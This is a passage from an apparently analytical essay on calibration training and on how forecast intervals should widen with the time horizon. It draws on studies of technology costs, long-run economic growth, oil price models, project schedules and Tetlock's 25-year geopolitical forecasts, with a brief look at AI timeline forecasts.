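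Paying people for good intervals has not solved the problem either. In *Incentives to learn calibration*, Dargnies and Hollard (2009) gave 53 people in Paris half an hour of training that paid more for narrower intervals, but only if they contained the truth. On a later test, the trained group's 90% intervals contained the truth 53% of the time, against 48% for 34 untrained people, a difference small enough to be chance. This was not a fair test of whether money helps, because the payments didn't reward 90% intervals. Participants had to choose an interval within a wide reference range, and someone who thought every value in that range equally likely would have earned the most by covering half of it, which gives a 50% hit rate. The interval score does reward honest intervals, although Dargnies and Hollard believed that no payment scheme could.

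### A general shift towards less confidence

The evidence mostly suggests that calibration training simply makes people less confident about everything. If it taught them to judge their own uncertainty, they would widen the intervals that were too narrow and narrow the ones that were too wide.

Kelly and Mandel could tell the two apart because their analysts started out overconfident on the intervals but underconfident on the true-or-false questions. After the course, their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions had grown from about 10 percentage points to about 14. Analysts who improved most on the intervals were no more likely than others to improve on the true-or-false questions. The course materials probably encouraged the added underconfidence, since they discuss overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and asking why an answer might be wrong tends to lower confidence whether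 or not it was too high.

Dargnies and Hollard found a similar pattern within the interval format. They also asked for 10% intervals, which should contain the true answer 10% of the time. Untrained people made theirs too wide, with a hit rate of 20%. Training should have led to narrower intervals, but trained people's typical interval was wider on seven of the ten questions and no narrower on the other three. Their hit rate was 24%, though the difference from 20% could be chance.

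In a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) measured how far people adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question. Fifteen people they had trained three to twelve months earlier answered 500 two-choice questions, as did 12 untrained people and eight experts (calibration researchers and their assistants). The measure was the rise in average confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in the percentage of correct answers, so a person who adjusts fully to difficulty scores 1.

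| Group | Overconfidence on all questions | Adjustment to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +5.7 points | 0.37 |
| Trained | −2.9 points | 0.30 |
| Experts | −6.8 points | 0.60 |

The trained group no longer showed the usual overconfidence, and this benefit had apparently lasted for months. But they were no better than untrained people at telling hard questions from easy ones. Participants overall answered about 58% of hard questions and 81% of easy ones correctly. If confidence changes by only 0.30 points for each point of accuracy, it rises by about 7 points across that gap. The experts adjusted their confidence more, but they had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they ended up underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group might have done well overall partly because the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

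People who give intervals can fail to adjust in the same way. Suppose that half of a forecaster's questions are hard, with errors four times as large as on the easy half, and that she gives every interval the same width. If her overall hit rate is 90%, her intervals contain the truth almost every time on the easy questions but only 80% of the time on the hard ones. Her easy intervals are about three times as wide as they need to be. She could pass a calibration test and still give intervals that are too narrow for distant events.

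Kelly and Mandel's analysts showed signs of the same problem after the course. They gave slightly narrower intervals for cities they knew better, but those intervals were slightly less likely to contain the true value. Individual results also varied widely. After the course, 20 of the 70 analysts had a hit rate of 0% or 100%, whereas we would expect eight or nine in a calibrated group.

### Transfer to other subjects

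Most training uses trivia because the answers are known and feedback is immediate. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) used intervals to test whether the benefit carries over to a person's own field. They asked 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering for 80% intervals on general knowledge questions. About half then received a document showing their own results and explaining how to improve. Everyone then took another general knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

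The trained group's hit rate rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge, but was only about 50% on petroleum engineering, where the untrained group did just as well. The trained students kept about half of their gain relative to their own first test, but none of it relative to the untrained students. The second comparison is more reliable because it allows for differences between the tests, but with only 25 people in the trained group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The format was identical in all three tests, so a change of subject alone may make people stop applying what they learned. Babadimas and colleagues suggest reminding people to use their training on the new questions, but they did not test this.

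Earlier experiments also found partial transfer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11 training sessions produced a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) found that training on general knowledge reduced people's overconfidence in their eyewitness memories but did not improve other measures of calibration. In an experiment that Adams and Adams described in 1961, eight people practised several very different tasks, including estimating the share of blue dots in a picture and lifting weights blindfolded. They were then better calibrated than eight untrained people when judging whether pairs of words had similar or opposite meanings. Varied practice may help people learn a general skill, though a trial this small is weak evidence.

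The app trial is more encouraging, because its students trained on general questions and then forecast football games. But the gain was modest, and the forecasts covered a single season. *Takeaways from calibration training*, one person's account of about 500 practice questions, describes good results overall but poorer calibration after each change of subject, until new feedback arrived. Of the predictions the writer gave a two-in-three chance, only three out of ten came true. Many of these predictions concerned situations that the writer could not model or compare with past cases. The pattern may be partly luck, because the writer found it only after looking at the results, but forecasts about the distant future often concern such situations.

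### Forecasts decades out

None of these trials scored forecasts made decades in advance. A trial of twenty-year forecasts that began today would not have results until 2046. Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by asking trained and untrained people for intervals about distant events and comparing the widths. This would show whether trained people also give wider intervals for distant events, but not whether those intervals were the right width.

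Calibration training probably helps less with distant forecasts than with trivia. Good calibration in everyday work seems to depend on quick feedback. Kelly and Mandel describe weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as very well calibrated, and all of them soon find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may get no feedback during a whole career. Distant forecasts also depend on events that nobody can yet know about, whereas people are unsure about trivia because they have forgotten the answer or never learned it.

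Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, warned on more basic grounds that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. A forecaster with consistent beliefs should expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose twenty long-range forecasts, each rightly given a 90% chance, will all come true unless there is a world war, in which case none will. The forecaster will be right either twenty times or never, and neither result matches 90%. With feedback, they could revise later forecasts once a war had begun.

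Even so, a general habit of giving wider intervals could help if distant forecasts are too narrow. Suppose someone's trivia intervals are 40% as wide as they should be, and training teaches them to give intervals 2.5 times as wide. Their 90% intervals for distant events may start at only 20% of the proper width. Widening these by the same factor would bring them to half the proper width, raise their hit rate from 26% to 59%, and improve the average interval score from 10.9 to 6.3 on the scale used earlier. But if the distant intervals had been the right width to begin with, widening them would have worsened the score from 4.1 to 8.2. The possible gain and loss are similar in size, so in this example training improves the score on average if the distant intervals are at least as likely to be far too narrow as to be about right.

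That condition probably holds for most people, given how common overprecision is on easier questions. Training also takes only an hour or an afternoon, and most of the benefit seems to come from the first round of serious feedback. People who forecast AI could make the skill more likely to transfer by practising on AI questions that resolve within months, such as benchmark scores or company revenues, and by deliberately applying the same steps to their long-range intervals. Forecasters who already give very wide intervals have less to gain and could overcorrect, as some calibration experts did.

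## How forecast error grows with the time horizon

Forecasts of more distant events need wider intervals. When a quantity has a long record, such as the price of a technology or the growth rate of an economy, we can work out how much wider by calculating how fast errors should grow with the forecast horizon, and check the result against history. How fast errors grow depends mainly on how long the record is compared with the horizon and on whether the trend stays the same.

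### Random shocks and an uncertain trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a constant percentage fall each year becomes a straight line. Each year, the log cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost.

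To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the trend as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it from the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive in each of the τ years. The variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK².
- Past shocks distort the estimated trend. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending the trend over τ years multiplies that by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

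Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the total is the sum of the two:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For example, with ten past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the variance is K² × (20 + 400/10), or 60K², so the standard deviation is about 7.7K. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, it would be about 4.5K. Someone who estimates the trend from ten changes but treats it as known will give 80% intervals that contain the outcome about 54% of the time.

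The table shows the standard deviation of the error in units of K.

| Horizon in years | Trend known | 40 past changes | 10 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 17.3 |

New shocks and trend error matter equally when the horizon τ is as long as the record. New shocks dominate at much shorter horizons, where the width of the error bars grows with the square root of τ, and trend error dominates at much longer ones, where the width grows almost in proportion to τ.

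A common alternative is to fit a straight line through the past data and use the scatter around it as the error. This assumes that the cost returns to the line after every shock, so the interval hardly widens with the horizon. If the shocks are permanent, the interval will be far too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts that assumed permanent shocks were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

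Measuring more often doesn't make the trend any more certain. The average yearly change is the latest value minus the earliest, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. Monthly data would give a better estimate of the size of the shocks, but not of the trend. In the formula, m is therefore the number of years the record covers, however many measurements it contains.

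The forecaster usually has to estimate K as well, and a short record may happen to contain unusually small shocks. Estimating K from m past changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.3 for ten changes and 2 for five. Measured this way, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve.

### A test on the costs of past technologies

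Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year with enough data, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs. They divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks so they could pool errors from volatile and stable technologies.

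The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks coming in runs, with a year of unusually fast progress often followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well at almost every horizon.

But they chose the strength of the runs to make the formula fit. The average they measured directly from the individual series was much lower, and with that value the formula predicted errors that were too small. Some of the extra error may therefore have another cause, such as changes in the trend. Whatever the cause, doubling the variance makes an interval about 41% wider.

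When Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 past changes instead of five, their forecast errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts for stable trends. If the trends had changed often, the older data would have been misleading, and adding it would have helped less.

The test probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the researchers chose technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. Early forecasters could not have known which trends would last. At horizons beyond 11 years, there were also signs that progress was slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

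Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24, and that of milk by 0.02 with shocks of 0.02. For DNA sequencing, the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. On average, the size of the shocks was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement. A forecaster who uses shock sizes from a slow-moving field will therefore give intervals that are too narrow for a fast-moving one.

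Farmer and Lafond also used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their data covered 33 past changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and shocks of about 15%. They put the chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Their figures imply an 80% interval for 2030 of about 4 to 56 cents, in 2013 dollars. If the shocks had been independent instead of coming in runs, the chance of a higher price would have been about 1%.

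### Replacing time with experience

Forecasts might improve if they were based on a cause of progress instead of the passage of time. An experience curve, for example, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derived the corresponding formula for forecast error and tested it on 51 products and technologies, nearly all from the same dataset.

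Experience curves did only slightly better than time trends. Cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, because adding up many years of output smooths out yearly swings. When growth is perfectly steady, the two methods give the same forecasts and the same error formula. The test also gave experience curves an advantage by using actual future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production, which adds error.

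The new formula also implies that intervals for a fixed date should be wider if we expect the inputs to progress to grow faster than before. Suppose that cumulative production grew steadily during ten past changes but will grow twice as fast over the next 20 years. The forecaster has to extend the curve over as much new production as 40 years would have brought at the old pace, so trend error contributes four times as much variance. The standard deviation rises from 7.7 yearly shocks to 13.4.

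### When the growth rate itself drifts

So far, we have assumed that the trend is constant and only has to be estimated. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a method for forecasting the average growth rate over a future period, such as the next 25 years, when the long-run growth rate may itself drift.

If the long-run growth rate is constant, the average growth rate becomes easier to predict as the period gets longer, because good and bad years cancel out. Dividing the earlier variance by τ² gives K² × (1/τ + 1/m), which falls as τ rises. The size of the economy still becomes harder to predict, because even a small error in the average growth rate adds up over many years. If the long-run rate drifts, the average can also become harder to predict over longer periods.

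A few decades of data aren't enough to show which case applies, so Müller and Watson allow a range of values for a parameter that describes how long changes in the growth rate last. At one end of the range, changes tend to reverse, and at the other, the growth rate wanders without returning to any fixed level. They start by treating all values as equally likely, update on the data, and combine the resulting forecasts. Because quarterly ups and downs can mislead a forecaster about the long run, they use only the slow movements in the data, which for the US series are swings of about 11 years or longer.

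This interval has the right hit rate on average across these possibilities, but may be too narrow for some of them. Müller and Watson therefore also give a more cautious interval, which they widen where necessary so that it hits at least as often as stated for every pattern of drift in a broad family. The table shows their 90% intervals for average yearly growth in US GDP per head, based on data from 1947 to 2014.

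| Years ahead | Standard interval | Cautious interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 3.7% | the same |
| 25 | 0.7% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% to 2.8% | −0.6% to 2.9% |
| 75 | 0.9% to 2.7% | −0.9% to 3.2% |

The standard interval narrows with the horizon because US growth showed little sign of drifting over those years. The cautious interval widens from 25 years onward because drift remains possible. Over 75 years, the standard interval puts GDP per head at between about 2 and 7.5 times its starting level, while on the cautious interval it could halve or grow elevenfold.

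Economic records are too short to test such forecasts properly, so Müller and Watson also used daily financial data. They took 260 days of data at a time and forecast the average over the next 130. For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which drifts a lot, 90% intervals that assumed a constant average contained the actual value only 24% of the time. The standard intervals contained it 73% of the time, and the cautious ones 85%.

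The size of the shocks can change too, and this sometimes makes intervals too wide. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster in 1946 using US data from 1901 onward. The method gives this forecaster a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over the next 46 years, and the actual figure was 2.1%. But the economy became much calmer after the war, and with the smaller post-war shocks the interval would have been only 1.3% to 2.4%. Nobody in 1946 could have known the shocks would shrink, and many forecasters expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

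### Hit rates at 10, 25 and 50 years

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) is the broadest test of long-range economic forecast intervals. It compares six simple models on 136 series, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries, with about 150 years of data for most series. Each model started with 48 years of data and gave a 68% interval for the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Lunsford and West then moved forward one year at a time and repeated the forecasts.

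They divided the variables into two groups. Stable variables, such as GDP growth and inflation, tend to return to a long-run average. Wandering variables, such as interest rates and exchange rates, can stay far from their old levels for decades. The table gives the median hit rate, which should be 68%, for four of the models. In the "fading shocks" model, each departure from the average shrinks by a fixed proportion every year, while in the random walk departures never fade.

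| Model | Stable, 10 years | Stable, 25 years | Stable, 50 years | Wandering, 10 years | Wandering, 25 years | Wandering, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Fading shocks | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Müller and Watson's method | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

For stable variables, the fading-shocks model and Müller and Watson's standard method were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. For wandering variables, only the random walk did well at both horizons. Lunsford and West (2026), the version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, reaches the same conclusions.

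Choosing the wrong model made the intervals far too narrow or far too wide. At 25 years, 68% intervals had a median hit rate of 9% when the forecaster assumed a constant average for a wandering variable, and 98% when they assumed a random walk for a stable one. Müller and Watson's method is meant to avoid this choice, but its intervals were still too narrow for wandering variables.

Hit rates also varied widely around the medians. For wandering variables at 25 years, the middle half of the random walk's hit rates ran from 39% to 84%, so a forecaster with a single series can't count on the median result. Lunsford and West still judged the model reasonably calibrated, because the outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts.

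The interval score tests whether the extra width was justified. For stable variables at 25 years, fading-shocks intervals were typically about 50% wider than constant-average ones but scored about the same, because they missed less often. For wandering variables, random-walk intervals were more than six times as wide as constant-average ones and typically scored 17% better.

No model was well calibrated at 50 years, but this is weak evidence that good 50-year intervals are impossible. Each series contained only about two separate 50-year test periods, compared with ten at the 10-year horizon and four at the 25-year horizon. The countries also went through the same depression and world war, so the 136 series provide far fewer than 136 independent tests.

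### Forecasts of the effects of development programmes

Some forecasts concern the effect of an action, where there is no long series of past data to extrapolate. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how errors grow in such cases, using eight randomized trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. The analyst used a statistical model to predict each programme's later effects from its early results, then compared the predictions with what the trials measured.

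The analysis compared predictions of the same result over different time horizons, to separate the effect of the horizon from the difficulty of the question. For example, a prediction of deworming's effect on income after ten years has a horizon of eight years if it uses two years of results, and four years if it uses six.

Forecast noise, measured as average squared error, grew roughly linearly, by 0.0009 squared standard deviations of the outcome a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to a typical error of about 0.13 standard deviations. Independent shocks would produce a linear rise in squared error if trend error were small, so the result fits the formula.

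The evidence is weak, however. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise in error ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the errors may not have grown at all, and Rethink Priorities had too little data to rule out a curve. The shape of the rise matters greatly beyond the range of the data. A final estimate combines the forecast with what one believed beforehand, and if the rise stays linear, the forecast's share of the weight should fall to 10% after about 560 years. Under two other plausible curves, it would fall to 10% after 68 years or after more than 13,000. Trials with long follow-ups may also be unusually predictable, since researchers are more likely to keep following programmes that seem to have lasting effects.

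### How fast intervals should widen

These results suggest a starting point for any quantity with a long record. If the trend is stable and the record is several times as long as the horizon, the width should grow with the square root of the horizon. Growth should be faster when the record is short or the trend drifts:

| Situation | Effect of doubling the horizon on the width |
|---|---|
| Stable trend, record much longer than the horizon | 1.4 times as wide |
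| Stable trend, horizon grows from one to two times the record | 1.7 times as wide |
| Stable trend, horizon much longer than the record | 2 times as wide |
| Trend follows a random walk | 2.8 times as wide |

In the last row, the variance of the total error grows with the cube of the horizon because a change in the trend affects every later year, so the effects of early changes build up for longest. All four rows concern the value of a quantity in a given year, and converting that to a range of dates takes a further step.

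When the record is short, even an interval that widens at the right rate is probably too narrow. The next table takes the earlier forecast, made 20 years ahead from ten past changes, and adds one source of error at a time. It shows how far the 80% interval extends on either side of the central forecast. The right-hand column assumes yearly shocks of 10%.

| What the interval allows for | Width on each side, in yearly shocks | Factor above or below the central forecast |
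|---|---|---|
| New shocks only | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Error in the trend as well | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Error in the size of the shocks as well | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Runs of good and bad years as well | about 14 | about 4 |

On a logarithmic scale, the full interval is two and a half times as wide as the simplest one, but it assumes that the trend will stay the same for 20 years, which ten years of data can't establish. Farmer and Lafond had to pool dozens of technologies to estimate the effect of runs, and Lunsford and West gave their models 48 years of data before making the first forecast.

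A short record is also likely to miss rare events. Suppose that a field's trend changes abruptly once every 25 years on average, at random times. A ten-year record has a 67% chance of containing no abrupt change, but there is a 55% chance of at least one in the next 20 years. A forecaster who relies on that record will probably see a steady trend and give an interval that leaves out the largest source of error. The formula therefore gives a minimum width, and anything known about abrupt changes in similar fields is a reason to widen the interval further.

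## Why complex questions need more width than a model gives

An interval from a fitted trend allows only for the errors that show up in the data. It leaves out four other sources of error: the model may be wrong, the process behind the data may change, the outcome may depend on several linked steps, and people may read the question in more than one way. Many questions about distant, complex matters have all four.

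### Wrong models and changing processes

In 1980 and 1981, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten prominent models of the world oil market under twelve sets of assumptions about economic growth, oil reserves and other inputs. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that under a typical set, the projected prices for 2000 ranged from $40 to $80 a barrel in 1981 dollars, and that no model under any set had oil cheaper in 2000 than in 1980. But the price fell by nearly 40% between 1981 and 1985, and by more than half in the first six months of 1986.

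The models forecast different prices but shared important assumptions. In all ten, OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, met whatever demand was left after other countries' production. Nine underestimated how much those other countries could produce. The process that set prices then changed. Saudi Arabia had been cutting output to support the price, but in 1986 it and some of its neighbours raised output to win market share. Averaging the ten models would not have helped, because none of them forecast cheaper oil in 2000.

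*Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) separated the causes of errors in oil price forecasts. Until 1986, most of the error came from wrong inputs for economic growth and non-OPEC oil supply. After 1986, a larger problem was how the models represented demand's response to prices, which better inputs would not have fixed.

When an organisation has published forecasts for many years, its past errors are a good guide to how wide its error bars should be, because they include errors of every kind. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 18 quantities that the US Energy Information Administration forecasts every year. It put a bell curve around each new forecast, with a spread taken from earlier errors. For all 18 quantities, this described the uncertainty better than the agency's own high and low scenarios.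 However, correcting the forecasts for their past bias usually made them worse, which suggests that past errors were a better guide to the size of the next error than to its direction.

### Mixing a model with a wider one

Most complex questions have no such record, so the forecaster has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

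P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the probability rises to just over one in a million. The same allowance for error would barely change a calculated chance of 10%. Allowing for model error therefore matters most for outcomes that are nearly impossible according to the model.

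Ord and his co-authors divide soundness into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If a forecaster puts these at 90%, 80% and 97%, the chance that all three hold is about 70%. The 97% for calculations is not too pessimistic, since one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

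Suppose a trend model centres its forecast for an event on 2060, with a standard deviation of four years. The forecaster gives this model 70% of the weight and gives the other 30% to a model with the same centre and a standard deviation of twelve years. The combined probability of each outcome is 70% of the first model's probability plus 30% of the second's.

| Event comes after | Trend model | Wide model | Mixture |
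|---|---|---|---|
| 2064 | 16% | 37% | 22% |
| 2068 | 2.3% | 25% | 9.2% |
| 2072 | 0.13% | 16% | 4.9% |
| 2076 | 0.003% | 9.1% | 2.7% |

The chance of a date after 2064 rises by a factor of 1.4, while the chance of a date after 2072 rises by a factor of 36. The 80% interval becomes about one and a half times as wide, going from 2055–2065 to 2052–2068, and the 98% interval becomes more than twice as wide, going from 2051–2069 to 2038–2082.

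The probabilities need averaging, not the ends of the intervals. Averaging the ends of the two 98% intervals with the same weights gives 2045–2075, but the averaged probabilities leave a 6.5% chance outside that range, rather than the 2% a 98% interval should leave.

The weights should also change as evidence arrives. If the event has not happened by 2068, the trend model will have predicted poorly, and the weight on the wide model should rise from 30% to 83%. A forecaster who had used only the trend model would have no other model to shift weight to.

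Combining forecasting methods only helps if at least one of them rests on different assumptions from the others. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors weighted three methods to allow for doubt about which was best, but this didn't allow for a break in the recent progress that all three relied on.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave "all-things-considered" dates for a superhuman coder beside those from its models. The adjustment moved the median one or two years later in all three comparisons, but in one it also moved the upper end of the range from 2044 to 2040. Lowering the upper end can be reasonable if the outside considerations are evidence against late dates, but doubt about the model should never narrow a range by itself. A month later, an update to one of the models moved its median from 2028 to 2030, so the choice of model mattered.

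### Several linked steps

Suppose a new kind of power station needs a prototype, then a licence, then a factory. Each step takes four years on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so the 80% interval for each step runs from 1.4 to 6.6 years. The total averages twelve years regardless of how the steps are related, but its spread depends on whether they tend to run late together.

If the three delays are independent, their variances add up to 3 × 4 = 12. If half of each step's variance instead comes from a shared cause, such as a shortage of money or engineers, the independent halves add up to 3 × 2 = 6. The shared cause moves all three steps at once, so it moves the total three times as far as it moves any one step and contributes 3² × 2 = 18. The variance of the total is then 6 + 18 = 24, twice what it was with independent delays.

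| Source of the delays | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval for the total | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 3.5 years | 7.6 to 16.4 years | 1% |
| Half from a shared cause | 4.9 years | 5.7 to 18.3 years | 5% |
| Entirely from a shared cause | 6.0 years | 4.3 to 19.7 years | 9% |

A forecaster who assumes the steps are independent when half of the variance is shared will give 80% intervals that contain the outcome only 64% of the time. Adding up the three lower ends and the three upper ends gives the right interval only in the last row, where the steps always move together. The shared cause widens the interval in both directions, because good funding would speed up all three steps.

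GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a similar example for building a house. When related trades had a correlation of 90%, the median completion date moved by only a day, but the 80th percentile moved a working week later. Analysts usually have no data on such correlations, so they have to guess them. It may be easier to model the cause of the correlation. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* describes a method in which the analyst gives each risk a probability and a factor by which it multiplies durations, then applies the risk to every step it would affect.

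The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* lists factors that can make matters worse in large projects, including common staff, the state of technology and optimism. Optimism is easy to miss because it comes from the forecaster, not the project. Someone who underestimates one delay has probably underestimated the others.

Steps that run at the same time cause a different error. If all of them must finish, the slowest one sets the date, as GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains. If the prototype, licence and factory had gone ahead at the same time, each would have had an even chance of being ready within four years. But the chance that all three were ready would have been only 12.5% if their delays were independent, or 25% if half of the variance were shared. A forecast for the whole project therefore needs a later centre than the median of a single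 step, as well as the right width.

### Vague questions and the missing record

A forecaster also has to allow for disagreement over what counts as the event. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of users, millions or billions. More data about computers would not have settled that. It is better to ask a precise question, but a forecaster who can't make the wording precise can treat each interpretation as a separate model and combine the resulting dates. This is a serious problem for forecasts of human-level AI because the term has many meanings.

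Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy collected that example in 2019, when he tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that the old forecasts could teach him very little, for several reasons:

- Many were too vague to judge, such as a forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.
- Some were precise but hard to check. For a forecast that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000, the available sources had no figures for that exact year.
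- Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.
- There was usually no simple rival forecast to show how hard the questions were.
- Few forecasters had reason to expect that anyone would check.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study, but it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, which produced some odd verdicts. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

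The same problems affect the more pessimistic findings. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) cites a study by Fye and co-authors that found long-range technology forecasts were less successful than random guesses, but Muehlhauser found the study's model of random guessing unconvincing. Both he and Tarsney also point out that people often misread the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early work on political experts. The experts' accuracy declined towards chance after about five years but did not reach it.

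The forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* permit a rough test. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. The experts gave high ratings to the forecast of direct satellite broadcasts to homes and low ratings to the forecast of human hibernation.

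Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual items, but wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They put a second list of "less likely" innovations at odds between one to five and five to one, which implies chances above 83% for items on the first list. On that reading they were hugely overconfident, though the experts often disagreed about the vaguer items.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

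The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists.

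The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every case a probability equal to the observed frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
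| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Part of that growth was unavoidable, because borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and 23% within 25, which gave longer forecasts more changes to predict. But the forecasters' advantage over the base rate also shrank. On borders, their scores were about a third better than the base rate's at five years and little more than a tenth better at 25. The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was still half that of the base rate.

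*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures the same thing in a way that depends less on how common the events were. It reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing would give 50%. The nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25 years. For generalists the figure fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

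The specialists' 25-year forecasts averaged between 71% and 75% for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all tested weapons, and 1% for Taiwan. Generalists put the first three at just over 50%. Both groups gave Iran about an even chance.

Tetlock and his co-authors favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. Building a bomb requires known technical steps and a government that wants to take them, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

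Forecasters in both subjects raised their probabilities too little as the horizon grew. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the shorter horizon gave a lower probability for the longer one than this formula implies. The risk may not have been constant, but the calculation is an easy check on any cumulative probability curve.

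The study shows that forecasts can retain some skill over 25 years, but not that they usually do. Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and concede that the questions were easy and the period calm. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could not give an answer between 0 and 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Some judgments of what had happened were also open to dispute. Counting a change in the border between China and India, one of 40 border questions, would have worsened the 25-year score from 0.15 to 0.17.

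### When extra width is a mistake

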